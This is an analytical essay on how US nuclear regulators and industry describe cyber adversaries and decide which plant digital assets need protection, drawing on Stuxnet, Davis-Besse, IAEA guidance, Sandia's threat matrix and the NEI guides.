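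Davis-Besse is a common counterexample to the claim that isolation works, but the plant was not isolated, because the contractor's connection let Slammer in. The incident shows that isolation is hard to maintain, not that it fails once in place. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report supports the same point. Nuclear facilities contain thousands of digital systems, and their owners do not always keep records of the connections up to date, so a licensee may believe a system is still air-gapped after a contractor has connected it to another network.

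Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, is a better test. It attacked the control system of the centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. It pushed the centrifuges beyond their design limits while operators saw signs of normal running. Stuxnet did not stop Iran's enrichment, but Boulanin and Ogilvie-White judge that it probably slowed it. According to the accounts they cite, it arrived on infected flash drives and on the mobile devices of contractors who had legitimate access.

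Stuxnet supports both sides of the argument. It shows that well-resourced attackers can reach equipment without a direct route over the internet. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded more broadly that air gaps, firewalls and antivirus programs would probably "crumble" before a determined attacker with enough resources. But Stuxnet used the routes that the argument from isolation predicts, and a licensee can restrict them by banning personal devices, scanning every memory stick and requiring contractors to use the plant's own laptops. The Initiative's forecast is an expert judgement, not based on a measured failure rate, and it concerns defences that nobody is actively monitoring. The Initiative recommended adding staff who can detect and disrupt an intrusion, rather than reconnecting the plant.

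Isolation therefore deals with much of the problem of remote access. Head count and distance matter again, because a person or a device has to travel to each plant. Early access is less useful to attackers who cannot send new instructions. The lack of exercises is also less serious, since an inspector can check whether staff would let an unscanned memory stick through. However, this check tests a route into the plant and not the attacker.

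Three difficulties remain. Malware on a laptop can exploit an unknown flaw as well as a remote hacker can, so the effect of an attack is still unpredictable. A supplier may sell the same product to many plants, so an attacker who compromises that product could still attack them simultaneously without anyone visiting them. No exercise can show that the plant would defeat every attacker who fits the description.

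The argument also applies only to systems a licensee can isolate, and emergency communications have to reach the outside world. Boulanin and Ogilvie-White warned that small modular reactors might send control system data to remote data centres. If they do, a growing share of the industry would be less isolated.

### Enemies of the United States and non-state actors

One way to limit a cyber adversary is to exclude governments, which have the most money, staff and time. The NRC's exemption for enemies of the United States seems to do this already. Section 50.13 of its regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to provide measures "for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Section 52.10, *Attacks and destructive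 acts*, extends the exemption to another licensing route and to companies seeking approval for a site or a standard reactor design. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the agency could leave enemy action and sabotage out of a licensing decision, according to the legal citation site Syfert.

The exemption covers only measures whose specific purpose is defence against an enemy. If the DBT requires a firewall, the licensee must install it even though a foreign intelligence service might also try to get through it. It is less clear who counts as an enemy, because the section does not define the word and the phrase "other person" extends it beyond governments. During the 2007 rulemaking, commenters complained that the NRC had not explained why an organisation like Al-Qaeda would not count as an enemy.

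The NRC replied that the 1967 rule, section 50.13, was mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The DBT describes capabilities and not sponsors, so an attack can exceed the DBT without falling under section 50.13, or the reverse. A licensee would not have to defeat a criminal gang with a weapon far beyond the DBT, even though no government was involved. If a foreign government sent an attacker who fitted the DBT, the defences built for other attackers should still work. Industry commenters feared that any increase in the DBT would conflict with section 50.13. The NRC disagreed, because private guards might acquire better capabilities and could then reasonably be expected to face a stronger opponent.

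In June 2026 the NRC described the DBT differently, in a proposal to relax its rules on Safeguards Information. Licensees may currently store this information only on computers with no network connection. The proposal would let authorised people view it from networked computers, provided that the system kept it from being copied onto unapproved machines. The NRC argued that the current restrictions were inconsistent with, among other things, "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors".

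This remark gives a reason for changing how licensees store documents. It does not change the DBT in section 73.1, which still mentions neither governments nor non-state actors. The remark can also be reconciled with the 2007 position, since the NRC may have modelled the attacker's capabilities on terrorist groups while requiring licensees to stop anyone with those capabilities, whoever they work for.

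For an armed attack, that reading leaves little doubt about who must do what, because few groups other than armies have tanks or missiles. Responsibility is less clear for a cyber attack. A government could steal a plant's security details and pass them to a terrorist group, which would still fit the non-state description but know far more than it could have learned alone.

### Stuxnet and the unidentified attacker

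When a US licensee finds a program like Stuxnet in its controllers, nobody may know who sent it, but section 50.13 matters only if the sender was an enemy of the United States. Stuxnet came to light in 2010. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it, and Boulanin and Ogilvie-White still attributed the claim to him in 2014. A licensee cannot design its defences around a fact that may emerge years after an attack, if at all.

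Investigators sometimes infer a government's involvement from the quality of an attack. They did so with Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into US military computers in the early 2000s, which they traced to China and thought too well coordinated to be private work. This inference becomes less reliable as tools spread, because the quality of an attack may reflect the skill of whoever wrote the program rather than whoever used it.

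Deterrence might make the uncertainty matter less, though Stuxnet weakens that argument. General Keith Alexander, a former head of US Cyber Command, was confident that foreign leaders expected the United States to trace a major cyber attack and respond to it. If he was right, governments have a reason to leave power plants alone in peacetime, and an exemption for attacks by enemies adds little risk to the public. But if Sanger is right about Stuxnet, two governments sabotaged a nuclear facility in peacetime because they expected the benefits to outweigh the risk of exposure.

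The NRC tests an adversary's capability rather than its identity, but different parts of Stuxnet would give different results. A small group could use flash drives and contractors, which resemble the hand-carried equipment and inside help already in the DBT. The program itself required close knowledge of one control system and a way to mislead its operators, which suggests a government's resources. The DBT's public text has only three words on cyber attack, and they do not specify which part should decide the result.

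A workable limit on the licensee's duties would require it to control memory sticks, contractors' devices and suppliers' products, whoever was using them, because it can do that without knowing who the attacker is. The licensee would not have to prove that its controllers could withstand any program a foreign government might write. If such a program got through, the licensee would still have to notice that its equipment was behaving wrongly and shut it down safely, whoever had written the program.

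## Ways to write down a cyber adversary's capability

A regulator that wants to specify more than "A cyber attack" can list the attacker's attributes, rank the attacker's overall strength, or classify the attacker by what they could do to a plant's control equipment. It can also specify the routes to a device without describing the attacker. These methods can lead to different requirements for the same attacker and device, as an invented example shows.

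The attackers are a group with six technical members who want to sabotage a nuclear plant. Five can break into ordinary office networks, and the sixth used to program industrial controllers for a water company. None has worked at a nuclear plant. They buy malicious software instead of writing it, hide their work fairly well and have enough money for six months. A contractor who services laptops at the plant sympathises with them and tells them about its routines.

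The target is a pump that sends cooling water to safety equipment. A controller (a small industrial computer) starts and stops the pump, and operators watch its flow and pressure on a screen. The controller's network sends data out through a one-way device and accepts nothing from outside. Twice a year, a technician connects a laptop to the controller to update its software.

### The IAEA's list of attributes

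The IAEA wants the threat assessment behind a DBT to cover adversaries' computer skills as well as their weapons and numbers. These skills include knowledge of control systems, testing software for weaknesses, tricking staff into helping, and disguising where an attack comes from. Officials should also consider capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated, attacks in several stages over a long period, and products tampered with before delivery.

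Officials who apply the IAEA's five tasks to the invented group face two difficult decisions. The first is whether to drop the group at the screening stage. They could do so because it lacks nuclear knowledge, but not because of the one-way device. The IAEA advises caution about dropping anyone and wants the reasons in writing. If they keep the group because the contractor might supply that knowledge, they must later decide how much help the contractor would give, when they adjust the attributes for policy reasons. Nobody knows whether the contractor would do more than talk, so officials might assume that the contractor would also tamper with a laptop.

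The IAEA's model DBT has six cyber attributes, each with a menu of possible entries.

| Cyber attribute | Choices in the IAEA's model | Entry for the invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Standard tools, malware, tools the adversary has developed | Standard tools and malware |
| Expertise | Tricking people, using commercial tools, writing new tools, office systems, process control, the plant's own IT system | Tricking people, commercial tools, office systems, process control |
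| Hardware tools | Computer, mobile phone, connection to cables, routers | Computer |
| Influence over the supply chain | Yes or no | No |
| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks | Repeated attacks |
| Contributing insider | Authorised access; control of plant systems as a user, administrator or outside vendor | Authorised access |

The table gives far more detail than the NRC's three public words, but its entries mostly name kinds of capability rather than amounts. It also has no row for unknown software flaws, although the guide elsewhere counts knowledge of software vulnerabilities as a capability.

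The entries also don't show which of two adversaries is stronger. One group might write its own tools but give up after a single attempt, while another buys its tools and keeps trying for years. Officials need to compare such groups because the IAEA expects the state to set a capability threshold above which the state, rather than the plant's operator, is mainly responsible for defence.

The licensee uses the DBT to work out attack scenarios with the regulator. In one scenario, the contractor puts malware on the technician's laptop, the technician connects the laptop to the controller, and the malware later stops the pump. The licensee must design defences that would defeat this attack. Each scenario should include the attacker's route, the time needed to get through each barrier and the probability of detection.

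Those figures are hard to obtain for computers. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, published in 2021, four months after the DBT guide, says there is no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risk. A licensee's estimate that malware has a 20 per cent chance of getting past a scanner would therefore be mostly judgement.

The same publication asks each operator to write a more specific description of the threats to its own site, using evidence such as malware samples and fraudulent emails staff have received. It also includes an "unwitting insider", the category missing from the NRC's public DBT. In the example, this is the technician, who doesn't know the laptop is infected.

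### Representative threat statements

A representative threat statement is the IAEA's simpler alternative to a DBT. Officials follow nearly the same steps, usually with less rigour and fewer agencies, and do not tailor the result to a particular facility. They can write separate statements for different kinds of target, including computers that cyber attackers might single out.

The more important difference is who uses the description. A regulator gives a DBT to the licensee, which uses it to design its own defences. With a representative threat statement, the regulator works out the attack scenarios itself and turns them into prescriptive requirements, which name the measures the licensee must take. The licensee need not see any threat information.

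In the pump example, a regulator using a representative threat statement might order every plant to scan laptops before connecting them to a controller. A licensee that scanned its laptops would comply, even if its pump had another weakness that the regulator had not thought of. Under a DBT, the licensee would have to look for that weakness itself. A DBT therefore demands more skill from the licensee, and the IAEA warns that it requires more resources from both the regulator and the licensee.

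The IAEA recommends DBTs mainly where an attack could have severe consequences. It also suggests considering one for less dangerous facilities if the threat assessment is too uncertain, as many assessments of cyber adversaries would probably be.

The IAEA bases its guidance on member states' experience and gives them 120 days to review each draft, so officials can probably carry out the procedure. But this does not show that the resulting descriptions resemble real attackers, and the guide does not compare any past DBT with later attacks.

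### Sandia's eight-level Generic Threat Matrix

A scale can rank adversaries by capability. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) describes one with eight levels, the Generic Threat Matrix, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Most details about the strongest adversaries are classified, so power companies cannot use them to design defences. With the matrix, an analyst with clearance can assign a group to a level and tell a company the level without naming the group.

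The matrix groups an adversary's attributes into commitment and resources. Commitment covers intensity (how determined the group is), stealth, and the time it can spend. Resources cover the number of technical staff, cyber knowledge, "kinetic" knowledge (of physical attack), and access to the target. Level 1 adversaries are the most capable. Li, Rowland and Hewes reprint the matrix in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, where "I&C" stands for instrumentation and control.

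| Level | Time | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
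| 6 | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Intensity and stealth are both high at levels 1 to 3, medium at levels 6 and 7, and low at level 8. Level 5 has high intensity and medium stealth.

An analyst scores a group by rating it on each attribute and comparing the ratings with the eight profiles. Many groups will not match any profile exactly, and for these *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) instructs analysts to choose the most similar one.

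The invented group has medium intensity, stealth and cyber knowledge, and low kinetic knowledge. Its access is medium because of the contractor. It has six technical staff and six months. Level 6 matches the group on five of these seven attributes, more than any other level does, so the group is at level 6.

In *An Adversary's View of Your Digital System*, McCrory, Parks and Hutchinson describe how a Sandia team that tests systems by planning attacks on them turns an adversary's capability level into requirements. The team draws a graph with the attacker's possible starting points on the left, the attacker's goals on the right and the necessary steps between them. It then removes the attacks that are beyond the adversary's capability. Designers can use the remaining attacks to decide where to add protection or a sensor.

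In the pump example, the level alone would leave out the most important fact about the group, which is that it has inside help. Level 6 means low access, so a licensee that knew only the level might exclude every attack that needs such help. The licensee would still have to keep the technician's laptop off the office network, where the group could infect it remotely. But it might not check the work of the contractor who services the laptop, even though the laptop is the easiest route to an isolated controller.

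The ranking can also mislead when the attack is purely digital. A group at level 2 ranks above one at level 3 overall but has less cyber knowledge, so the level 3 group may be more dangerous to a computer. Mateski and colleagues warn that even a group at level 8 may achieve the same objective as one at level 1, through luck or an unprotected weakness.

Li and colleagues criticise the matrix because it measures motivation and resources better than skill. They point out that ready-made attack software reduces the knowledge and time an attacker needs, so a weaker group might carry out an attack the matrix associates with level 1. The matrix has no attribute for bought or copied tools.

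Sandia seems to treat the eight profiles as a starting point. McCrory and colleagues report that their team rarely uses the matrix unchanged. When they fitted it to a set of attacker types published by the IAEA, they added a column for knowledge of nuclear engineering. They placed recreational hackers at level 8 and nation states at level 1 or 2, but militant opponents of nuclear power anywhere from level 3 to level 7. That range is too wide to give a licensee much help in deciding how much protection to buy.

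To validate the matrix, Duggan and colleagues analyzed attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps to an attacker's goal, and did case studies of a high-level, a mid-level and a low-level threat. Three cases can show that the profiles are plausible, but they are too few to establish how often analysts would agree on a group's level or whether higher-level groups succeed more often. Five years later, Mateski and colleagues still described the practice of measuring threats as immature. They used the matrix in a method for assessing threats to US civilian agencies, and valued it partly because it should make different analysts' results consistent.

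### Three levels of skill and four effects

Li and colleagues propose a simpler scale based on what an attacker knows:

- An IT hacker can break into ordinary computers and networks.
- An industrial control system (ICS) hacker can do the same and also understands industrial controllers and the formats in which they exchange commands.
- A nuclear process hacker has all these skills and also understands the target plant, including its control logic, its normal range of temperatures and pressures, and the information on operators' screens.

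The authors treat knowledge of the physical process as the main barrier to serious harm. Their evidence is CRASHOVERRIDE, malicious software for attacking electricity grids, which the security company Dragos analysed in 2017. Dragos concluded that attackers could reuse it at once in Europe and, with small changes, in North America. It could also be extended to other industries, but the attackers had not demonstrated knowledge of other industrial processes. This is good evidence that tools spread easily within an industry, but weaker evidence that they will not spread between industries, because it comes from one program and one group of attackers.

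The model links each kind of attacker to four effects on a control function, taken from IAEA guidance. From best to worst, the function is unaffected, it fails, it behaves unexpectedly in a way that operators can see, or someone alters it without their noticing. The authors call this last effect "indeterminate". They estimate how often each effect would occur if the attacker had an opportunity to compromise a vulnerable, unprotected system.

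| Attacker | No effect | Failure | Visible unexpected behaviour | Unnoticed alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT hacker | Often | Most often | Less often | Rarely |
| ICS hacker | Less often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Nuclear process hacker | Rarely | Often | Often | Most often |

Three test scenarios illustrate the differences. An IT hacker floods the network so that operators lose contact with a controller. This attack requires no knowledge of the equipment. An ICS hacker sends the controller a forged stop command. A nuclear process hacker intercepts the sensor readings and replaces them with false ones. For instance, a dangerously abnormal water level could be made to look normal, so that no alarm sounds.

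The licensee has to detect each attack in a different way. It can detect the flood from unusual volumes of traffic. The forged command travels in a message that looks ordinary from outside, so the licensee has to inspect the message's contents. It must also check the temperatures, pressures and settings of the process itself to detect the false readings.

The invented group counts as an ICS hacker because one of its members programmed controllers. Under this model, the licensee should expect the pump to stop or visibly malfunction. The licensee would need equipment that detects a stop command when the pump should be running, and operators who can switch to another pump. It would have less reason to prepare for false flow readings, which the Generic Threat Matrix does not distinguish from any other kind of attack.

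The three levels are based on the assumption that skills accumulate in a fixed order. A plant engineer with a grievance who knows the pump thoroughly but has no idea how to break into a network would not fit any level. The model also doesn't estimate whether an attacker can reach the controller, because opportunity is one of its assumptions.

The three scenarios that Li and colleagues say can verify the table of likelihoods are a weak check, because they come from the same model. They show that each effect is possible, but justifying "often" or "rarely" would require a count of real or simulated attacks. The 2006 failure at Browns Ferry gives some independent support for one entry, since heavy network traffic stopped two pumps without anyone sending them a command. Li and colleagues also assume, without testing this, that an ICS hacker could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences.

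### Five attack pathways

A licensee can use the five attack pathways in the NRC's inspection procedure without knowing anything about the attacker. It takes each device in turn, checks which pathways lead to it, then closes or controls each one. The output is a list of measures for the device. For the pump controller, the list might be:

- **Wired network:** confirm that the one-way device is still the only link to other networks.
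- **Wireless:** remove or disable any radio in the controller.
- **Portable media:** keep one laptop solely for updates, and scan any memory stick before connecting it.
- **Physical access:** lock the controller's cabinet and record who opens it.
- **Supply chain:** check that software updates and spare parts are the ones the manufacturer supplied.

The list covers the technician's visits, which a licensee that looked only for network connections would miss. But the pathways do not determine how strong each measure should be. A scanner that recognises known malware might stop a program the invented group had bought, but would probably miss one a government had written for this controller. Both programs arrive by the same pathway, so the licensee needs some description of the attacker to decide whether the scanner is good enough.

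The method also leaves out what happens after an attacker gets through. The list for the pump does not include an independent measurement of flow, which might be the only way to discover false readings. The method does not deal well with people who have permission to use a pathway, either. A lock or a log will not stop the contractor if handling the laptop every month is part of the job.

The five pathways are a checklist, not a scale, so validating them means checking whether real attacks ever arrive by another route. Slammer reached Davis-Besse through a wired connection, and Stuxnet reportedly reached Natanz on flash drives and contractors' devices, so both incidents fit the list. The malicious software updates that licensees reported to the NRC fit the supply chain pathway. These cases support the list, but they are few, and investigators may have missed attacks that came another way.

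### How the requirements change with the facts

The methods' results differ more when the facts about the group or the pump change. Suppose the group recruits 14 more programmers. In the Generic Threat Matrix, its staff rises from "ones" to "tens", so it now resembles level 5 more than level 6. Level 5 includes medium access, so the licensee would start to prepare for inside help, even though the contractor was already there and the extra programmers may not make the laptop any more dangerous. The results of the three-level model and the five pathways don't change.

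Suppose instead that the contractor copies the pump's control logic and normal operating limits, and the group learns to use them. The matrix still puts the group at level 6. In the three-level model, the group becomes a nuclear process hacker, and the licensee now needs a way to detect false readings. The licensee could also try to keep the group from reaching that level by protecting those documents as carefully as the controller. The list of pathways stays the same, because copying a document is not a route to the pump.

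A DBT would include the new knowledge only after officials had learned of it and revised the text. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, for example, and an earlier one if the threat changes significantly. It also recommends agreeing in advance on extra measures that plants can adopt quickly when the government raises the threat level.

If the licensee fits a wireless sensor to the controller, it has a new pathway to control and a new scenario to consider under the DBT. The group's level on either scale stays the same, because both scales describe only the attacker.

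A regulator therefore has good reason to combine pathways with a description of capability. *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007) includes adversary profiles and attack paths among the five elements it treats as necessary for a full analysis. The pathways show which basic measures every plant needs, whoever the attacker is, and the description of capability helps determine how strong those measures must be and what the licensee must do if they fail.

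The harm-based method of Rowland and colleagues limits the damage from a poor estimate of the attacker, because that estimate can only raise a device's level of protection. In one worked example, a system that controls the nuclear reaction starts at the second-strictest of five levels. They move it to the strictest because its large network would give a capable attacker more ways in. Likewise, the licensee would control all five pathways to the pump even if officials thought the invented group was weak. It would add an independent flow measurement if the DBT included an attacker who understood the plant.

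## Deciding which digital assets the rule covers

A licensee protects only the devices on its list, however well officials describe an attacker. Paragraph (a) of Section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations names the functions to be protected, but paragraph (b) leaves each licensee to list the devices. Making the list takes a lot of work because a typical plant contains hundreds of systems, according to *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute also publishes NEI 10-04, a guide to identifying the critical digital assets (CDAs), and NEI 13-10, a guide to deciding how much protection each one needs.

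### From functions to devices

A licensee that follows this guidance works through five steps:

1. It lists the safety, security and emergency preparedness (SSEP) functions that its plant performs, such as shutting down the reactor, detecting an intruder or calling in emergency staff. The plant's safety analysis report and risk assessment already describe many of them.
2. It finds the critical systems, whether or not they are digital. A system is critical if it performs or affects one of these functions, supports or protects a system that does, or gives an attacker a route to one.
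3. It finds the digital devices that belong to those systems, protect them or connect to them. If staff carry data between two machines on a memory stick, the machines count as connected, even across an air gap.
4. It decides which devices are critical. Under NEI 10-04, a device is a CDA if its compromise would harm an SSEP function or a service that the function needs, such as power or ventilation. It is also a CDA if it guards the boundary of a network that contains other CDAs, or if an attacker could use it to cause certain shutdowns through the balance of plant (the equipment that turns the reactor's heat into electricity).
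5. It records what each device does and what would happen to the system and the function if an attacker compromised it. Staff then trace every connection from the device to its far end, on foot where they can, and look for cables that the plant's records omit.

In the second step, the licensee has to assume the worst case and ignore any protection already in place. Otherwise, a licensee could leave a pump controller off the list because a firewall protects it, and then nobody would have a duty to keep that firewall working.

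Devices that are isolated from networks also stay on the list. The NRC guide advises licensees to protect a standalone computer as diligently as a networked one, since someone could insert infected media or add a wireless accessory without realising that it opens a connection.

The hardest category to apply is "important to safety", which includes equipment outside the safety systems. NEI 10-04 has six questions for identifying such equipment. One is whether the system gives operators up-to-date information about the plant during an accident. The display that the Slammer worm disabled at Davis-Besse would probably qualify. Another is whether experience or a risk assessment has shown that the system matters to public safety. Answering these questions requires knowing how attackers get into computers and what each pump and valve does, so the NRC recommends a team that has both kinds of knowledge.

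### Balance of plant and the electric grid

An attack on turbine controls could stop a plant supplying electricity to the grid without damaging the reactor. Before 2010, it was unclear which regulator's cyber rules covered that equipment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, had approved cyber security standards for power companies in Order 706, but the order exempted facilities that the NRC regulates. NRC staff read section 73.54 as covering systems whose compromise could directly or indirectly lead to radiological sabotage. Equipment that mattered only to the grid could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

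FERC's Order 706-B closed the gap by applying the electricity standards to any balance-of-plant equipment that section 73.54 did not cover. A licensee could then have to satisfy two cyber regulators, each responsible for different equipment in the same plant.

On October 21, 2010, the Commission decided "as a matter of policy" to interpret section 73.54 as covering balance of plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". A month later, NRC staff told the Commission that they interpreted this as equipment that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, which determines whether the nuclear reaction speeds up or slows down. Turbine and feedwater controls can affect reactivity by changing how much heat leaves the reactor. Licensees added the equipment to their cyber security plans, out to the first connection with the offsite grid.

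The decision was meant to give plants a single cyber regulator, according to *Endorsement of NEI White Paper* (Gross, 2020), a letter and proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute. But the NRC cannot limit the powers Congress gave FERC, so the two agencies signed an agreement in September 2015 on how each would use its authority at nuclear plants.

### Hundreds or thousands of assets

When the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote its model cyber security plan, the industry expected "small handfuls" of digital assets to need an assessment. Plants instead identified "many hundreds if not thousands", according to the Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017), the fifth revision of NEI 13-10. Even plants with no digital safety systems had lists that long.

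The Institute wanted a narrower rule, so it had a reason to stress large numbers, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees with it about the scale. In *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021), the Commission acknowledged that the number of CDAs had "far exceeded" its 2009 estimate and that it had therefore underestimated the cost of the rule. Both organisations describe the number only broadly, so it is hard to tell how much it varied between plants.

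Part of the growth came from large numbers of small devices. One company complained that inspectors counted backup valve position indicators, which operators might consult when something goes wrong. It said these alone added hundreds of components to the programme without making the plant safer.

Licensees also interpreted the test for balance of plant equipment in different ways. Gross reports that some took "affecting reactivity" to mean a change of more than 20 per cent in the reactor's thermal power, while others included any uncontrolled change. Two identical plants could therefore have had very different lists of digital assets.

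Caution probably contributed too. The NRC found that many licensees had conservatively listed devices that might not need protection. They had good reason, since inspectors could find a violation if a licensee left out a device that belonged on the list, whereas an unnecessary entry only cost money.

Every CDA needed a documented assessment, and supporters of a narrower rule argued that the expense competed with plant modifications that could improve safety. They did not show that it had displaced any particular modification, but their general point is sound. A plant has a limited number of people who understand both its equipment and computer security, and documenting valve indicators leaves them less time for the reactor protection system.

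### The 2014 petition to narrow the rule

On June 12, 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, asked the NRC to rewrite the scope of section 73.54. Under its proposal, the rule would have covered only systems associated with equipment that was needed to prevent reactor core damage or spent fuel sabotage, or whose failure would cause an emergency shutdown. The institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* called this the most important near-term regulatory improvement in the field.

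The petition compared the rule with physical security. Guards protect "target sets", the equipment that attackers would have to disable to damage the core or spent fuel. The Institute argued that both programmes exist to prevent radiological sabotage, so the cyber programme should not cover equipment whose loss could never cause it. It listed fax machines, pagers, radios, hand-held calibration tools and some calculators as examples of devices with no connection to sabotage.

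The NRC denied the petition on August 10, 2021, seven years after receiving it. It agreed that target sets define what guards must protect from physical attack, but gave three reasons why the cyber rule had to be broader. First, an attacker could damage the core indirectly by interfering with something a safety system relies on. Second, emergency systems limit the harm to the public after sabotage, even though they do not prevent it. Third, an attacker may be able to use a device that cannot damage the core to reach one that can.

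The argument about routes is the best answer to the comparison with guards. An intruder who puts malware on a calibration tool may reach every instrument that technicians later connect to it, whereas smashing the tool would bring the intruder no closer to the reactor. This argument does not justify listing every pager, and the NRC did not claim that it did. The agency replied that each licensee had to decide from its own analysis whether a device could harm an SSEP function, and could exclude any device that could not.

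The NRC gave the same answer about plant process computers, which two commenters wanted to exempt. Whether such a computer is critical depends on what else the operators can use, and a national rule cannot specify that for every plant. When Davis-Besse lost its process computer in 2003, for instance, operators still had analog instruments.

The Institute argued that the 2010 decision had expanded the rule to cover balance-of-plant equipment. The NRC disagreed because the 2006 draft already covered systems that could indirectly cause sabotage. The words "important to safety" are broad enough to support the NRC's reading. But FERC had found a gap, and the NRC had needed a policy decision to bring the equipment in. Licensees could therefore reasonably have thought in 2009 that their turbine controls were outside the rule.

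The NRC attributed the long lists to how licensees had carried out the rule, not to the rule's wording. The wording partly supports this, because it limits the duty to assets whose compromise would do harm. But when many licensees make the same mistake, the instructions are probably unclear. To address the problem, the NRC kept revising the guidance with the industry.

Commenters' positions mostly followed their interests. Of 19 submissions, 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. Opponents warned that a well-meaning employee could connect infected media to an isolated system, and that disabling emergency communications could keep a plant from alerting responders. The NRC agreed that narrowing the rule could weaken protection.

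### Four classes of consequence in NEI 13-10

While the petition was pending, the industry was already reducing the work for each asset. NEI 13-10 keeps low-consequence devices on the list but lets licensees protect them with fewer measures. The 2017 edition has four classes.

| Class | Which devices belong | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Support only an emergency function, and staff have an independent way to perform it | Four baseline measures |
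| Balance of plant | Could affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance, but have no other safety role | Seven baseline measures, plus six controls if a compromise could shut down the reactor |
| Indirect | Perform no safety-related function, and staff can detect a compromise and compensate before it harms safety or security | Seven baseline measures |
| Direct | All other CDAs | The full set of controls in the licensee's plan |

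Four of the seven baseline measures apply to every class of device: controlling portable media, reviewing changes before making them, checking regularly that the equipment works, and confirming that the protections remain in place. The other three are keeping the device in a guarded area, having no wireless networking, and isolating the device with an air gap or one-way device. Emergency devices don't need these three because many of them have to communicate with the outside world.

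Direct is the default class, so a licensee has to justify any lighter treatment. The Indirect class requires the most analysis. Suppose a digital controller cools a room full of electrical equipment, and the room would take four hours to overheat if the controller failed. The licensee could classify the controller as Indirect if staff read the temperature every hour and could bring in fans well before the equipment was at risk. It would have to document the time to overheat, the method of detection and the use of the fans. Staff would also have to use a thermometer that an attacker could not falsify through the controller.

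A licensee cannot use redundancy to move a device into a lighter class. Three identical backup controllers may protect against a random breakdown, but an attacker could disable all of them through the same software flaw. For emergency functions, a licensee can count an alternative that works differently, because the same attack is less likely to defeat both.

This can greatly reduce the work of assessment. Suppose a plant has 1,000 CDAs and a full assessment considers 100 controls for each, so the licensee must make and document 100,000 decisions. If 200 of the assets are Direct and the other 800 need only the seven baseline measures, the total falls to 25,600 (20,000 + 5,600), about a quarter as many. Licensees can reduce the work further by assessing similar devices together. If one company works out which technical category a transmitter model belongs to, others can reuse the result once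 they have confirmed that their own transmitters match.

According to the Institute, lighter measures give equal protection because a compromise of these devices has limited consequences. That holds if the licensee has understood the consequences correctly. It is less certain when an attacker compromises several devices together, because a licensee applies the Indirect test to one device, or one group of similar devices, at a time. In the cooling example, stopping the controller or falsifying a separate temperature display would be easy to notice alone, but an attacker might do both. Westreich (2014), in *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 1*, told the Institute that NRC inspectors can review a licensee's classification and that the NRC does not have to accept it.

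### Changes after the 2019 programme assessment

In January 2019 the NRC began an assessment of its whole cyber security programme for power reactors. One aim, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, was to find out how licensees were identifying their critical digital assets (CDAs). Industry representatives brought up how broad the lists were at the first public meeting. The NRC finished the assessment in July 2019 and decided to improve the guidance instead of changing the rule.

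The Institute then proposed changes in four papers, covering emergency preparedness, balance of plant, safety and security. The NRC accepted all four, and the Institute used them to revise both guides. On May 20, 2022, the NRC accepted the revised NEI 10-04 in its *NRC Review of NEI 10-04* and the revised NEI 13-10 in *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 7* (Sampson, 2022).

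For emergency equipment, the 2017 guide put a device in a class with lighter requirements if it had an independent backup. The new NEI 10-04 lets a licensee consider other ways of performing the function earlier, when it decides whether the device is critical at all, so some devices can stop counting as critical. The guide allows similar reasoning for systems that support security functions, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned licensees not to extend it to other kinds of device.

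The balance of plant paper added a numerical test, under which a device counts only if its compromise could cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance that reduces the plant's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit comes from the standards for the electric grid. At most plants, licensees could then protect isolated devices inside the guarded area through site-wide programmes, such as staff training, incident response and controls on portable media. The full baseline measures would remain for devices outside those protections and for plants whose loss would affect the grid more, such as those supplying it with at least 1,500 megawatts.

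Gross argued that the change would not affect nuclear safety, because the other questions in NEI 10-04 still identify equipment that matters to safety systems. The new test should also produce more consistent lists of covered equipment than the phrase "affecting reactivity". But it measures harm to the grid, while the Commission said it covered this equipment because of its connection to radiological safety. Equipment whose compromise could make reactor power swing repeatedly without disconnecting the plant would not meet the 15-minute test, and would remain covered only if the licensee answered yes to another question.

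### Classifying three devices

The first of three invented devices is a module in the reactor protection system that reads the pressure of the cooling water and signals the reactor to shut down when the pressure passes a limit. The module is a critical digital asset (CDA) because it is a digital part of a system that performs a safety function, shutting down the reactor. It also belongs to the Direct class, since NEI 13-10 lists pressure instruments that feed the reactor protection system as an example of that class. Adding identical modules in parallel would not change the result.

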